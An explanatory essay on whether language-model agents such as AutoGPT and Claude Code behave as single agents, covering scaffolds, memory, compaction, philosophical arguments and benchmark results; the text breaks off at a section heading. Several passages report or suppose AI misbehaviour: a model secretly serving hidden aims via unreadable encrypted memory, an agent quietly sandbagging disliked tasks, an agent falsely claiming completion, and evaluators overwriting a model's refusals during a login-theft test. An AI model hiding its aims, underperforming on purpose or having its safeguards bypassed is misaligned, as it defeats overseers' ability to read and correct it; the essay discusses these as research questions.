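# Do language-model agents such as AutoGPT act as single agents, and how widely are they used?

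## How a language model becomes an agent

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses actions and a second program carries them out. Developers call the second program a scaffold, a harness or a wrapper. It gives the model a task, runs the action the model chooses, returns the result and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. AutoGPT drew wide attention to these systems in spring 2023. It was a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue goals that a user typed in. As of 2026, companies sell similar agents that write software, search the web and do office work.

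Since language-model agents first appeared, people have asked whether such a system behaves like a single agent with lasting goals, or more like a series of separate text completions that share a file. They have also asked how often these systems are run, and how often they will be. Both answers depend on how the systems work, because most of what looks like persistence in an agent comes from outside the model.

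### One call to the model

A bare language model takes in text, returns text and stops. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the input into tokens, which are integers that represent words or parts of words. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text.

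The call leaves no trace in the model. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same afterwards as before. A chat feels continuous only because software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless and that they must supply the full history each time. It adds that the earlier replies in that history need not come from Claude at all. A developer can write a reply that the model never gave, and the next call will carry on from it. (Anthropic is also testing an option in which its servers hold the conversation between requests. There the server does the remembering, and it lets the conversation expire after five idle minutes.)

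ChatGPT's apparent memory of its users relied on the same technique. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these products, explained that ChatGPT kept a running summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it into the text of each new one.

In an ordinary chat, the user has a goal, writes a prompt, judges the answer and decides what to try next. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, the neuroscientist Seth Herd (2023) compares the user to executive function, the psychologists' term for the ways a brain steers its own thinking. AutoGPT gave most of the user's jobs to a script.

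### AutoGPT's loop

Before the first call, the user gives the agent a name, a one-line role and a list of goals. AutoGPT inserts these into a template, which Weng (2023) reproduces in a survey of early agents. The rest of the template is the same for every user. It lists a few constraints (a short-term memory of about 4,000 words, no help from the user) and twenty numbered commands, including searching Google, writing a file, starting another GPT agent and sending a tweet. It also gives some advice about self-criticism and efficiency, and a required format for the reply.

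That format has two parts. The first contains "thoughts": a main thought, the reasoning behind it, a bulleted plan, a self-criticism and a sentence to speak to the user. The second contains exactly one command with its arguments. The model writes the thoughts before the command, so they affect what it writes next. Weng describes an earlier method, ReAct, that also mixed written reasoning with actions. It did better than a version without the reasoning step, both on questions that needed outside knowledge and on decision tasks.

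In AutoGPT's source code from that spring, the program parses the model's reply, trying several repairs if the format is broken, then prints the proposed command and waits. The user can type "y" to allow it, allow several commands in a row, quit, or write feedback, which goes back to the model in place of a result. By default, the program stops for a human before each action, and only a setting called continuous mode skips this step. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* page, where the developers introduced the program, nevertheless presented it as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

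Once the user approves, the scaffold runs the command. It stores the model's reply, the result and any feedback as one memory entry, adds the result to the message history, and starts the loop again.

A separate file, AutoGPT's *chat.py*, builds the text for the next call. This part matters most to whether AutoGPT acts as a single agent. The text starts with the template, which includes the goals, followed by the date and time. Then comes the line "This reminds you of these events from your past", with up to ten memory entries that the program picks by comparing them with the last nine messages. If this opening block exceeds 2,500 tokens, the program drops memories until it fits. It then adds recent messages, working backwards from the newest, until only 1,000 tokens remain for the reply, and leaves out any older messages.

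The last line is always an instruction to pick the next command. According to a comment in the source code, it comes last because the material in between might "distract the AI and make it forget" what it is supposed to produce. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023) includes a log from 18 April 2023 with the three pieces in this order and nothing yet under the line about past events.

### A story about flowers in three calls

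stevenic, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, ran AutoGPT's loop by hand with GPT-4 and posted the results as *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The agent was called Story-GPT, and its only goal was to write a short story about flowers. The table shows what text the model receives at each call, using material from that run arranged in the order AutoGPT's code would use.

| Part of the text | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
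|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "You are Story-GPT, an AI designed to autonomously write stories"; the goal; constraints, commands and reply format | Same | Same |
| Date and time | Current | Current | Current |
| Events "from your past" | Empty | Reply 1 and its search result | Replies 1 and 2 with their results |
| Recent messages | None | Reply 1, asking for a search on "types of flowers and their meanings"; the result (white rose: innocence; yellow rose: jealousy; and so on) | All of that, then reply 2, asking for a helper called "Idea Generator"; the result, a one-sentence plot about a woman in a garden of white roses |
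| Last line | "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above" | Same | Same |

The first reply contained a seven-step plan: research flowers, think of story ideas, choose one and outline it, write a draft, edit it, make a cover image, and send everything to the user by tweet. Nobody had asked for an image or a tweet, but both were on the list of commands.

The second reply repeated the plan word for word, except for the research step, which was finished. The scaffold had pasted the old plan into the new prompt, and the model had copied out the remaining steps. In AutoGPT, a lasting intention amounts to this copying. The goal persists more reliably because it is in the template, which the model receives at every call.

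The second command was to start a helper agent that would think of story ideas. The request at first left out the flower meanings that the search had just found, so stevenic added a slot for such material and ran the step again. The helper then sent back its sentence about the garden. stevenic thought using a helper was pointless, because it made no decision that the main model could not have made. A rewrite without these helpers needed about half as many calls. stevenic also found that each reply reached the model twice, once as a memory and once as a recent message. The table shows the same duplication.

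A run ends when the model outputs the command that marks the task as finished. LangChain's *AutoGPT*, a version of the program from a company that makes tools for building agents, includes the log of a small job to write a weather report for San Francisco. The model's last reply contains the "finish" command and a statement that it has met all its objectives. Nothing else in the loop checks that statement. Many AutoGPT runs never got that far, and Herd noticed at the time that the program often repeated itself or strayed from its task.

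BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released the same spring, kept the plan in the program instead of in the model's reply. According to the *babyagi* README (Nakajima, 2023), the script keeps a task list and repeats four steps in an endless loop. It takes the first task, sends it to the model with the overall objective, stores the answer in a searchable database, and has the model add new tasks and reorder the list. The script uses separate calls with separate prompts to do the task, create new tasks and rank them, and Nakajima named each of these functions an "agent". Unlike AutoGPT, the basic script had no menu of commands and did its tasks by producing text. It had 105 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines.

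### What an agent of 2026 adds

The loop has hardly changed. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model replies with a tool call, a request that the scaffold print the file. The scaffold does so, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user without another tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs on a simple loop. Aktagon's *Dive into Claude Code* (2026), which summarises an analysis of the program's architecture, reports that 1.6% of the code deals with the AI's decisions and the other 98.4% is harness.

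Much of the difference is in the models. AutoGPT described its commands in plain prose and relied on the model to reply in a format that a parser could read. Weng remarked that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with formatting. Developers now train models to make tool calls. The scaffold sends the model a formal description of each tool, and the model returns its request as a separate item with named arguments. Claude Code has up to 54 built-in tools, and users can connect outside services such as Slack.

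Codex also handles history differently. It appends new material to an exact copy of the last prompt, so the model receives the full record of the run so far rather than memories selected by similarity. One reason is that this saves computation, since the server can reuse the work it has already done on an identical opening. The model still has no memory of its own.

The context window is the limit on how much text one call can handle, and even a long one eventually fills up. The scaffold then performs compaction, replacing the history with something shorter. In early versions of Codex, the user had to request this, and the model wrote a summary that became the new starting text. Codex now compacts automatically past a set length. The replacement includes an encrypted item that users cannot inspect. Bolin says it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

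According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, compaction keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. AutoGPT's goals were better protected because they were in a template that was never summarized. Users of coding agents usually state their goals in the conversation, which does get summarized. The main request will probably survive, but a condition mentioned only once, three hours earlier, such as "leave the old login page alone", might not.

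Agents usually rely on files to keep information across compactions and sessions. A Claude Code user can write standing rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the scaffold rereads the project's main copy from disk after each compaction. The model can also keep notes for later sessions, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Apart from such files, a new session starts blank. The scaffold also adds its own text to the model's input, such as a notice that a file has changed since the model last read it. Anthropic suggests that users check this added text if they see Claude following a rule they never wrote.

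An agent can also delegate part of a task to a subagent. The subagent has its own context window, which normally starts empty except for the instructions that the main agent writes. When the subagent finishes, the main agent receives a summary but not the intermediate steps. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code distinguishes subagents from "agent teams", an experimental feature in which several full sessions share a task list and message one another.

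AutoGPT's user approved actions by pressing "y". In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user is asked for approval far less often. Users can switch back to approving edits and commands themselves. They can also give the agent a test it must pass before it may stop. Without such a check, according to the glossary, only the agent decides when the work is done. This was also true of AutoGPT.

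### What it would take to be one agent

A unitary agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by one lasting set of goals and beliefs, whatever mechanism produces it. For example, someone who knows that a chess opponent wants to win, and knows how the opponent reads the board, can predict many moves without knowing how brains work. A model that forgets everything between calls might still be part of a unitary agent, as long as the scaffold restores enough information each time that the same goals still predict the system's behaviour.

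"One agent" can mean three things here, and they can come apart.

Unity over time means that the system pursues the same goal from the start of a run to its end, and from one run to the next. A person shows it when they set out to collect a prescription, take two phone calls on the way, find the pharmacy shut and go back the next morning. A language-model agent is most likely to lose its goal during compaction in the middle of a run, or when a new session starts blank.

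A system has unity across runs if it behaves in much the same way each time it starts the same task. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so two runs can diverge at an early step, and each then builds on its own history.

Unity across parts means that all the model calls or agents inside a system serve one goal. A restaurant has it when the waiter, cook and cashier all work on the order the customer placed. Story-GPT's helper would have been working on the right story, but without the research meant for it. This is a mild failure, more of information than of purpose, but a subagent that knows only what its instructions contain can fail in the same way.

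An agent might misread a task and persist with that misreading for six hours, then persist with a different misreading on a second attempt. Although each run would look like the work of a single-minded agent, the two runs would not look like the work of the same agent. Evidence for one kind of unity is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Academic computer science had definitions decades before language models, and these tend to require beliefs, reasoning, planning and control over actions. Companies use looser definitions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop, which includes a chatbot that runs two web searches before it answers. Other people reserve the word for systems that work unattended for hours, such as a Claude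 Code session on a remote server that continues after the user closes the laptop.

People disagree about which part of the system the word "agent" refers to. Bolin uses it for the harness, the program that calls the model, while Nakajima used it for single functions in a short script. For questions about lasting goals, it makes sense to treat the model and scaffold together as the agent, because the model's weights hold no record of the task and the scaffold does nothing with its records until a model reads them.

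The number of agents reported depends on how the source defines an agent. Suppose a programmer opens one session, asks for a change to a program, and approves every edit by hand, and the session starts three subagents. Someone counting models that use tools in a loop could report one agent or four, while someone counting systems that work unattended would report none. A company that logs tool calls might record two hundred events for the same session. A figure for how many agents are in use therefore means little unless its source states what it counted.

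## Arguments for and against calling a scaffold one agent

People who disagree about whether a model and its scaffold make one agent mostly agree about how the system works. Both sides accept that the model keeps nothing between calls and that a program pastes the goal back in each time. One side thinks that a goal stored in a text file and reread at every step still belongs to the system in a way that helps predict its behaviour. The other thinks the goal only appears to belong to the system as long as nothing changes the text.

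### The scaffold as the missing parts of a mind

Herd argues from neuroscience that the goal does belong to the system. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd compares a bare language model to a person who has excellent automatic language but no goals, no executive function and no memory of particular events. AutoGPT's script then fills the gaps. The user's goal gives the system a direction. The model splits that goal into subgoals, judges whether it has met the current one, and tries again or moves on. (Herd describes the judging as a separate call, though AutoGPT got the plan and the self-criticism in one reply.)

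AutoGPT's memory is more like human memory than it may seem. When something in the present resembles part of a past event, a person's hippocampus fills in the rest and the person remembers. AutoGPT does something similar when it searches for memories that resemble the latest messages. Its context window serves as working memory, since it holds both the goal and the information relevant to it.

This view draws on older research into cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind built from separate modules. In one of them, ACT-R, a central component selects the next mental step. Herd gives the language model that central role. If that is right, asking whether the model has goals is a bit like asking whether one region of a brain has them.

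Herd expects more from combining the parts than from any single part. For example, if an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, an extra call to the model could work out which step went wrong, and the scaffold could use the answer to find memories of ordering from similar websites.

Herd thought AutoGPT's transcripts left "little doubt" that the program was agentic in most of the important senses, because it pursued goals and made up its own subgoals. AutoGPT also got stuck in loops and got distracted. Herd pointed out that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia get distracted too, and concluded that the program needed more executive function. A scaffold could provide this by putting the long-term goal back into the prompt more often, or by occasionally prompting the model to check whether its recent steps seemed repetitive.

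That diagnosis may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If an agent that stays on task confirms the theory, and one that drifts off task merely needs another module, no transcript can be evidence against it. Adding several modules and seeing no difference would be evidence against it.

Herd wrote that a language model alone could not pause to think before an important decision. Since 2023, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the model now performs part of the executive function that Herd assigned to the scaffold.

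### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

In an essay for a contest on AI risk, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that a language-model agent has beliefs, desires and plans, which are sentences in its files. The scaffold gives each sentence its role by determining how the model uses it when the system chooses an action.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with residents that ran on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program records the resident's observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The model scores these for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the stream. One resident's backstory gave her the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She met everyone in town,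 invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

A later paper, *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), checks this example against the main philosophical theories of belief and desire. According to Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent. The planner meets this condition too, because little besides the party connects its long day of conversations.

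Jerry Fodor thought behaviour alone was not enough. He also required internal states that have content, cause things, and broadly obey the everyday rules of belief and desire (someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen will tend to go there). A stored sentence has content, and the program gives it effects. Fodor also thought that people think in an inner language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that a Smallville resident does so very literally, in English.

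They admit that some theories of belief count against their view. If belief requires conscious experience, these agents may be borderline cases at best. If a belief is whatever plays a particular role in the scientific account of human psychology, a text file may not qualify.

Even if the system has beliefs and desires, that would not make it one agent. A memory file can contain both "I want to hold a party" and "I want a quiet week alone", and on Fodor's account both could be desires. Dennett's standard is closer to what unity requires, because no one could use a set of conflicting sentences to predict what the system will do.

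A more worrying possibility is that the model has aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model that writes a Valentine's Day party plan that secretly serves some other purpose. They think this is unlikely for two reasons. The model gets no information that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no motive to mislead. Its weights also do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

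Neither reason holds up well today. The prompt in AutoGPT, which they list as an example of a language agent, described the model as an AI designed to act autonomously, and developers now train models to make tool calls. As for the notes, part of what Codex keeps after compaction is encrypted, so users cannot read it. This matters a good deal to their larger argument that agents with readable goals are much safer. In their illustrative figures, using such agents lowers the chance that uncontrolled human-level AI causes a catastrophe from about 10% to 0.05%.

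### Four conditions and four weaknesses

The sceptics' fullest statement comes from Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, who want developers to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. Before anyone can ask whether a thing plans or reasons, they argue, an observer must be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. They break this into four conditions:

- **Identifiability:** an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
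- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent from moment to moment during a session, though it can adapt.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent across separate sessions. If the same prompts and scaffold produce very different behaviour each time, there may never have been more than random model output.
- **Consistency:** its descriptions of itself do not contradict each other, and its actions fit its intentions.

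They say four properties of language models undermine these conditions. The model has no state, so its commitments are lost unless they are put back into its input. It is random, so the same prompt can produce contradictory answers. It is sensitive to wording, so a trivial rephrasing can substantially change the result. It also depends on language for everything. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but a language model responds to a description of the temperature, even if that description is misleading.

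Scaffolds exist largely to make up for such weaknesses. Perrier and Bennett answer that the memory a scaffold adds is just more text in the prompt. The model can still contradict it, and a badly chosen memory can make matters worse. Memory also makes it less clear where one agent ends and another begins. For example, two coding sessions might use the same model and share a file of notes but have separate histories. They could be two agents or one agent working in two sessions, and it is hard to say what would settle the question.

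They also conjecture that no scaffold can completely solve the problem, because the flexibility that makes language models useful also makes them unstable.

Of the four properties, the lack of state seems the least damaging, because it belongs to one component and the question is about the whole system. A laptop keeps its owner's documents on its disk, even though its processor does not store them. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that recognisably agentic behaviour appears only at the level of the whole system, so it is odd to count one component's lack of state against that system.

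Randomness matters more, mainly to whether separate runs count as one agent, but a scaffold's behaviour can vary without its goals varying. Someone who drives to work by a different road each morning is still going to work. Randomness counts against unity when the goals also change between runs.

Sensitivity to wording is a harder objection to answer. Only text carries the user's goal from one call to the next, and compaction rewrites that text into a summary. If a small change in wording can alter behaviour, every summary could shift the goal, even if it looks accurate to a human reader. A person, by contrast, usually keeps the same plan after hearing it in slightly different words.

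Perrier and Bennett report no measurements of how often this happens, and they call the extent of the problem largely an empirical question. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes numerical measures for it.

### A goal in storage and a goal in use

A year later, Perrier and Bennett (2026) made the objection more precise in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. They distinguished between each of an agent's rules reaching the model at some point over several steps and all of the rules reaching it at the same point.

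An agent could have a name, a role and a safety rule, but with only the name in the model's input at step one, only the role at step two and only the safety rule at step three. An examiner who asked about each item while it was in the input would get three correct answers and conclude that the agent knew who it was, even though the agent did not have all three in the input when it chose an action at any of the three steps.

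The logic is simple. Let p and q be two rules. If p and q are both active at some step, then p is active at some step and q is active at some step. The reverse does not follow. Perrier and Bennett construct an extreme case in which one rule is active on even steps and the other on odd steps. Every pair of neighbouring steps contains both rules and no single step does, so the agent fails every task that needs the two together. (They also define a score for each kind of presence.)

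Older software agents often avoided this problem because they kept beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consulted them together at each decision. A scaffold that retrieves memories by similarity may miss relevant ones. For example, a question about investments may retrieve material about investments but not the safety rules. An agent can also describe itself wrongly, such as when it tells a user that it never stores personal data while its memory module writes the whole conversation to disk.

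This proof shows that an agent can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that agents often do. AutoGPT's template kept the goals together at every call, and Codex's full record does the same until Codex compacts it. The risk applies to anything the scaffold leaves to retrieval or a summary.

The test is too generous in one respect. Perrier and Bennett count a rule that the agent holds as text as active when that text is in the model's input, but they acknowledge that a model can effectively ignore text in its input. An agent could therefore pass the test by having every rule in its input at every step and still disregard one of them.

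*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system built on a stateless model can be a lasting partner in conversation. They must explain how a correction durably constrains later behaviour instead of changing only one reply. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's explanation is that the program stores the correction and feeds it back to the model. Whether that is enough depends on how often the program feeds it back and how strongly the model responds to it.

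### The model as a simulator of characters

Another objection starts from how developers train language models. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text by people with incompatible aims. This stage rewards the model equally for accurately predicting a pacifist's speech or a general's, and never for bringing about a state of the world. On this view, the model simulates characters who may have goals but has none itself, much as the laws of physics govern people without having goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous writer janus.

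If the model plays a character with a steady goal, the whole system could behave like one agent, and the scaffold would only need to keep the story going. But the character lasts only as long as the text supports it. If the record of a run fills with repeated failures, another failure may be the most plausible next entry. That could be part of why AutoGPT got stuck in loops, though nobody has shown that it was.

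Developers train the models inside today's agents in a second stage, rewarding the answers they want. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think this stage mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, but they are unsure whether all of the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from that character. The possibilities range from a model that is a neutral engine running the Assistant to one that has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role. In between, the model might learn a simple mechanism for switching between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character cares about engagement.

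In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin, cut off just before the result. Heads meant a task the model prefers, such as a question about dice, and tails meant one it strongly prefers to avoid, such as planning how to poison a city's water. In this example, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. Before its second stage of training, the model gave the two results roughly equal chances.

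A neutral engine should have predicted heads and tails with equal probability. The user was speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the answer, but they did. Other observations suggest the opposite. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file. A model with firm goals behind the Assistant persona would presumably do something more purposeful. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much, which seems fair.

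Others think the second stage makes a bigger difference. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* contrasts a simulated chess grandmaster with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. The simulated grandmaster makes mistakes where a real one probably would, while AlphaZero tries to win from every position. The paper argues that language models trained with reinforcement learning now behave more like AlphaZero or, more exactly, like an agent that uses a simulator's output.

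If either account of the second stage is right, a language-model agent has a source of unity that people debating memory tend to overlook. Every call uses the same weights, and so has the same habits and preferences from training. A new session therefore keeps the same character even though it has no record of earlier tasks. Perrier and Bennett consider whether weights could serve as a kind of memory, and reject the idea because the information in them is hard to locate and unreliable. Their objection is fair for facts but weaker for broad preferences, which the coin experiment detected without anyone locating them in the weights.

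An agent may get its task from the scaffold and its character from the model, and the two can conflict. An agent that quietly does a poor job on a task it dislikes would have goals, possibly stable ones, but nobody could learn them by reading the scaffold's file.

### Coherent preferences and the money pump

Economists and decision theorists often apply a stricter standard, which requires an agent's preferences to be consistent. In particular, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of numbers could represent its preferences, because A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A.

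The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1, and the agent accepts each time. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. After a hundred of these cycles, it has lost $300.

An agent like this has no single ranking of outcomes to pursue, so one could argue that it is only a set of responses to separate offers, not an agent. The same argument could apply to a language model that chooses differently in each call.

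People also make inconsistent choices, and we still consider them agents. Someone choosing between flats may prefer the bigger of any two with similar rents, yet prefer the smallest flat to the biggest because the biggest costs far more. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles of this kind in a 1969 experiment with a series of gambles. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles had nearly equal odds, but chose the better odds when comparing the gambles at either end of the series.

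Passing the money-pump test also proves little, since a program that refuses every trade never loses money. The test is better understood as a measure of how well a single preference ranking describes a system's choices. Such a ranking describes people's choices fairly well in most areas of life and badly in some.

With language-model agents, it is also hard to tell a real cycle from noise. An agent with cyclic preferences completes the cycle every time, but an agent with no preferences, which accepts each offer with a probability of one half, still completes it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). A single loss of $3 therefore shows very little, and an experimenter would have to repeat the offers many times and vary their wording. Research on error-incoherence draws a related distinction between consistent mistakes and variation from run to run.

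Memory also changes the result. If a tester makes the three offers in three fresh calls, the model cannot detect that it is about to buy back what it started with. If the scaffold keeps a record of the trades, the model may detect this and reject the offer. The same model could then fail the test alone and pass it as part of an agent, as someone who locates agency in the whole system would expect.

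### Agency without a single mind

Companies, courts and committees also have to act consistently even though their members change. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that such bodies can be agents. In their view, an agent needs something that represents the world, something that represents its aims, and a way of acting on both, and a company can have these without having a mind like a person's.

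A group needs more than the sum of its members' views to act as a single agent. For example, a committee of three must decide whether to give a lecturer a permanent post, and its rule is to do so if the lecturer is good at both teaching and research.

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Give the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
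| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority finds the lecturer good at both teaching and research and still refuses the post. One way to avoid this is to vote only on teaching and research, then apply the rule to the results. The committee then grants a post that two of its three members would have refused. The procedure makes the decision coherent, and the decision belongs to the committee more than to the majority of its members.

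A scaffold can do something similar. If it prompts the model to decide afresh at every step, sensible answers may add up to an incoherent run. If it stores each decision and requires later calls to follow it, the run can be more coherent than the separate answers would have been. A bad procedure can also produce incoherent behavior from consistent parts.

Perrier and Bennett anticipate the comparison with corporations and cite List and Pettit on the subject. They answer that stable legal practices hold a corporation in place, and that nothing as reliable does this for a language-model agent. This is a good point, but it concerns how reliable the support is, and AutoGPT's unchanging template was quite stable. Companies do have a safeguard that these agents lack. The people at a meeting can usually remember what they decided if the minutes go missing, but a model has no other copy of an instruction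 that the scaffold drops.

### What experiments could check

The two sides expect different things, but much of their argument relied on few measurements. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses mainly in theoretical terms how memory and tools affect the cognitive status of language models, because little evidence is available.

If Herd is right that the scaffold supplies what the model lacks, the same model should do much better on long tasks with a scaffold than without one, and better still when the scaffold repeats the goal at the right moments. Sceptics think a scaffold only hides the model's weaknesses, in which case the gains should be inconsistent and should shrink on longer tasks or when the prompt changes.

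Editing an agent's stored sentences would test Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that a stored goal can be a desire. On their view, changing "plan a Valentine's Day party" to "plan a farewell party for the baker" should change the invitations, conversations and shopping to match, while rewording the original goal without changing its meaning should have very little effect. Perrier and Bennett would expect the rewording to alter the agent's behaviour too. If it altered behaviour about as much as the change of goal did, it would be hard to keep calling the sentence a desire.

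The distinction between storage and use suggests another test. An experimenter could give an agent a rule, record whether the rule's text is in the model's input each time it acts, and separately ask the agent to state the rule. Perrier and Bennett predict that the agent will sometimes state the rule correctly but break it anyway, mostly at steps where the rule was missing from the input. If violations were just as common when the rule was in the input, the problem would be the model, and better memory would not fix it.

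If the model is continuing a story, as the simulator view holds, an agent's goals should be easy to change through its history. An experimenter could test this by filling that history with the work of a careless or hostile character, leaving the instructions unchanged, and checking whether the agent's behaviour drifts towards the character's. If training has instead given the model stable preferences, it should resist the drift, and the same preferences should appear under different scaffolds and in new sessions with no shared memory.

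## Comparisons of models with and without scaffolds

Herd expected scaffolds to supply abilities that a model lacks, while the sceptics' view implied that gains from scaffolds would be inconsistent. Researchers have since run many thousands of tests that bear on this, though usually to find out which product works best, or whether a leaderboard ranks models or the software around them.

A study can keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the scaffold, or keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. If two runs differ in both, readers can't tell which caused the difference in results. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of the instruction files that users add to agents, strictly avoids such comparisons and reports every result for a named pair of model and scaffold. Since a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another, the most informative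 studies run every model in every scaffold.

Comparisons with no scaffold at all are rarer, because a bare model cannot open a file or run a program. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, language models alone solved under 5% of the problems and agents solved over 30%. Much of that gap can be explained without any claim about the agents' minds, since a programmer who could not run the code would also do badly. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a test in which very small models sometimes did worse with a minimal scaffold than with plain prompting.

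### AutoGPT under test

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, kept AutoGPT's loop but changed the model inside it, and ran tests in two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of a shopping site with over a million products, where the agent might have to buy a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size. The agent succeeds only if the product, options and price all match. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. For comparison, they included small models that had learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations.

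| Model | WebShop success (50 requests) | ALFWorld success (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

With the same scaffold, the success rate on chores ranged from zero to almost half, depending on the model. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on the shopping task because it could not write replies in the required format, so the scaffold had no actions to run. GPT-3.5 could use the format and bought something in 86% of its attempts, but it bought the right item in 12%.

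Yang and colleagues also changed the scaffold by adding suggestions from the imitation-trained model to the prompt. With five suggestions at a time, GPT-4's success rate in the shop rose from 24% to 32%, or four more requests out of 50. On the chores, where the suggestions were often repetitive and wrong, GPT-4 rejected most of them and improved slightly. GPT-3.5 followed too many of them, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3%.

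In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents similar in design to AutoGPT, using GPT-4 and Claude. They gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to stealing a student's login by email. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, all on simple tasks such as making a phone call or looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of its failed tasks.

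The email task shows how an agent could fail while still pursuing its goal. The target was a Harvard student who had agreed to take part. The main agent asked a subagent to research the student but left out the word "Harvard", and the subagent researched someone else with the same name. The main agent then tailored its email to the wrong person. It made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page from a written summary of the real one, and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. Story-GPT's helper had the same trouble on a smaller scale.

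The model also refused to continue ten times during this run, which was about 6% of the agent's actions. These refusals reflected a conflict between the scaffold's goal and the model's training. The human overseers replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model usually continued.

CORE-Bench gives the cleanest early measurement of how much a better scaffold could improve an agent's performance. In each task, an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code. On the hardest level, the agent must install the necessary software, work out which command to run, and find the answers in the output. Siegel and colleagues compared a nearly unmodified AutoGPT with CORE-Agent, an adaptation of it that they made in a few days. They added a check that the agent had submitted its answers in the right form, and hints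 about common mistakes, such as advice to identify the libraries the code needed before running it.

With GPT-4o, AutoGPT solved three of the 45 hardest tasks (6.7%), and CORE-Agent solved 21.5%. With the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AutoGPT solved 2.2% and CORE-Agent 16.3%, so CORE-Agent did better with the weaker model than AutoGPT did with GPT-4o. More time would not have helped much. Agents that failed often tried to install the same library repeatedly, and raising CORE-Agent's spending limit from $4 to $10 per task improved GPT-4o's score on a separate set of practice tasks only from 26% to 31%.

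This fits Herd's view that an agent benefits from a part that checks its work. But the hints came from Siegel and colleagues, who had read the failure logs, so the researchers supplied some of the executive function themselves.

### Scaffold swaps with newer models

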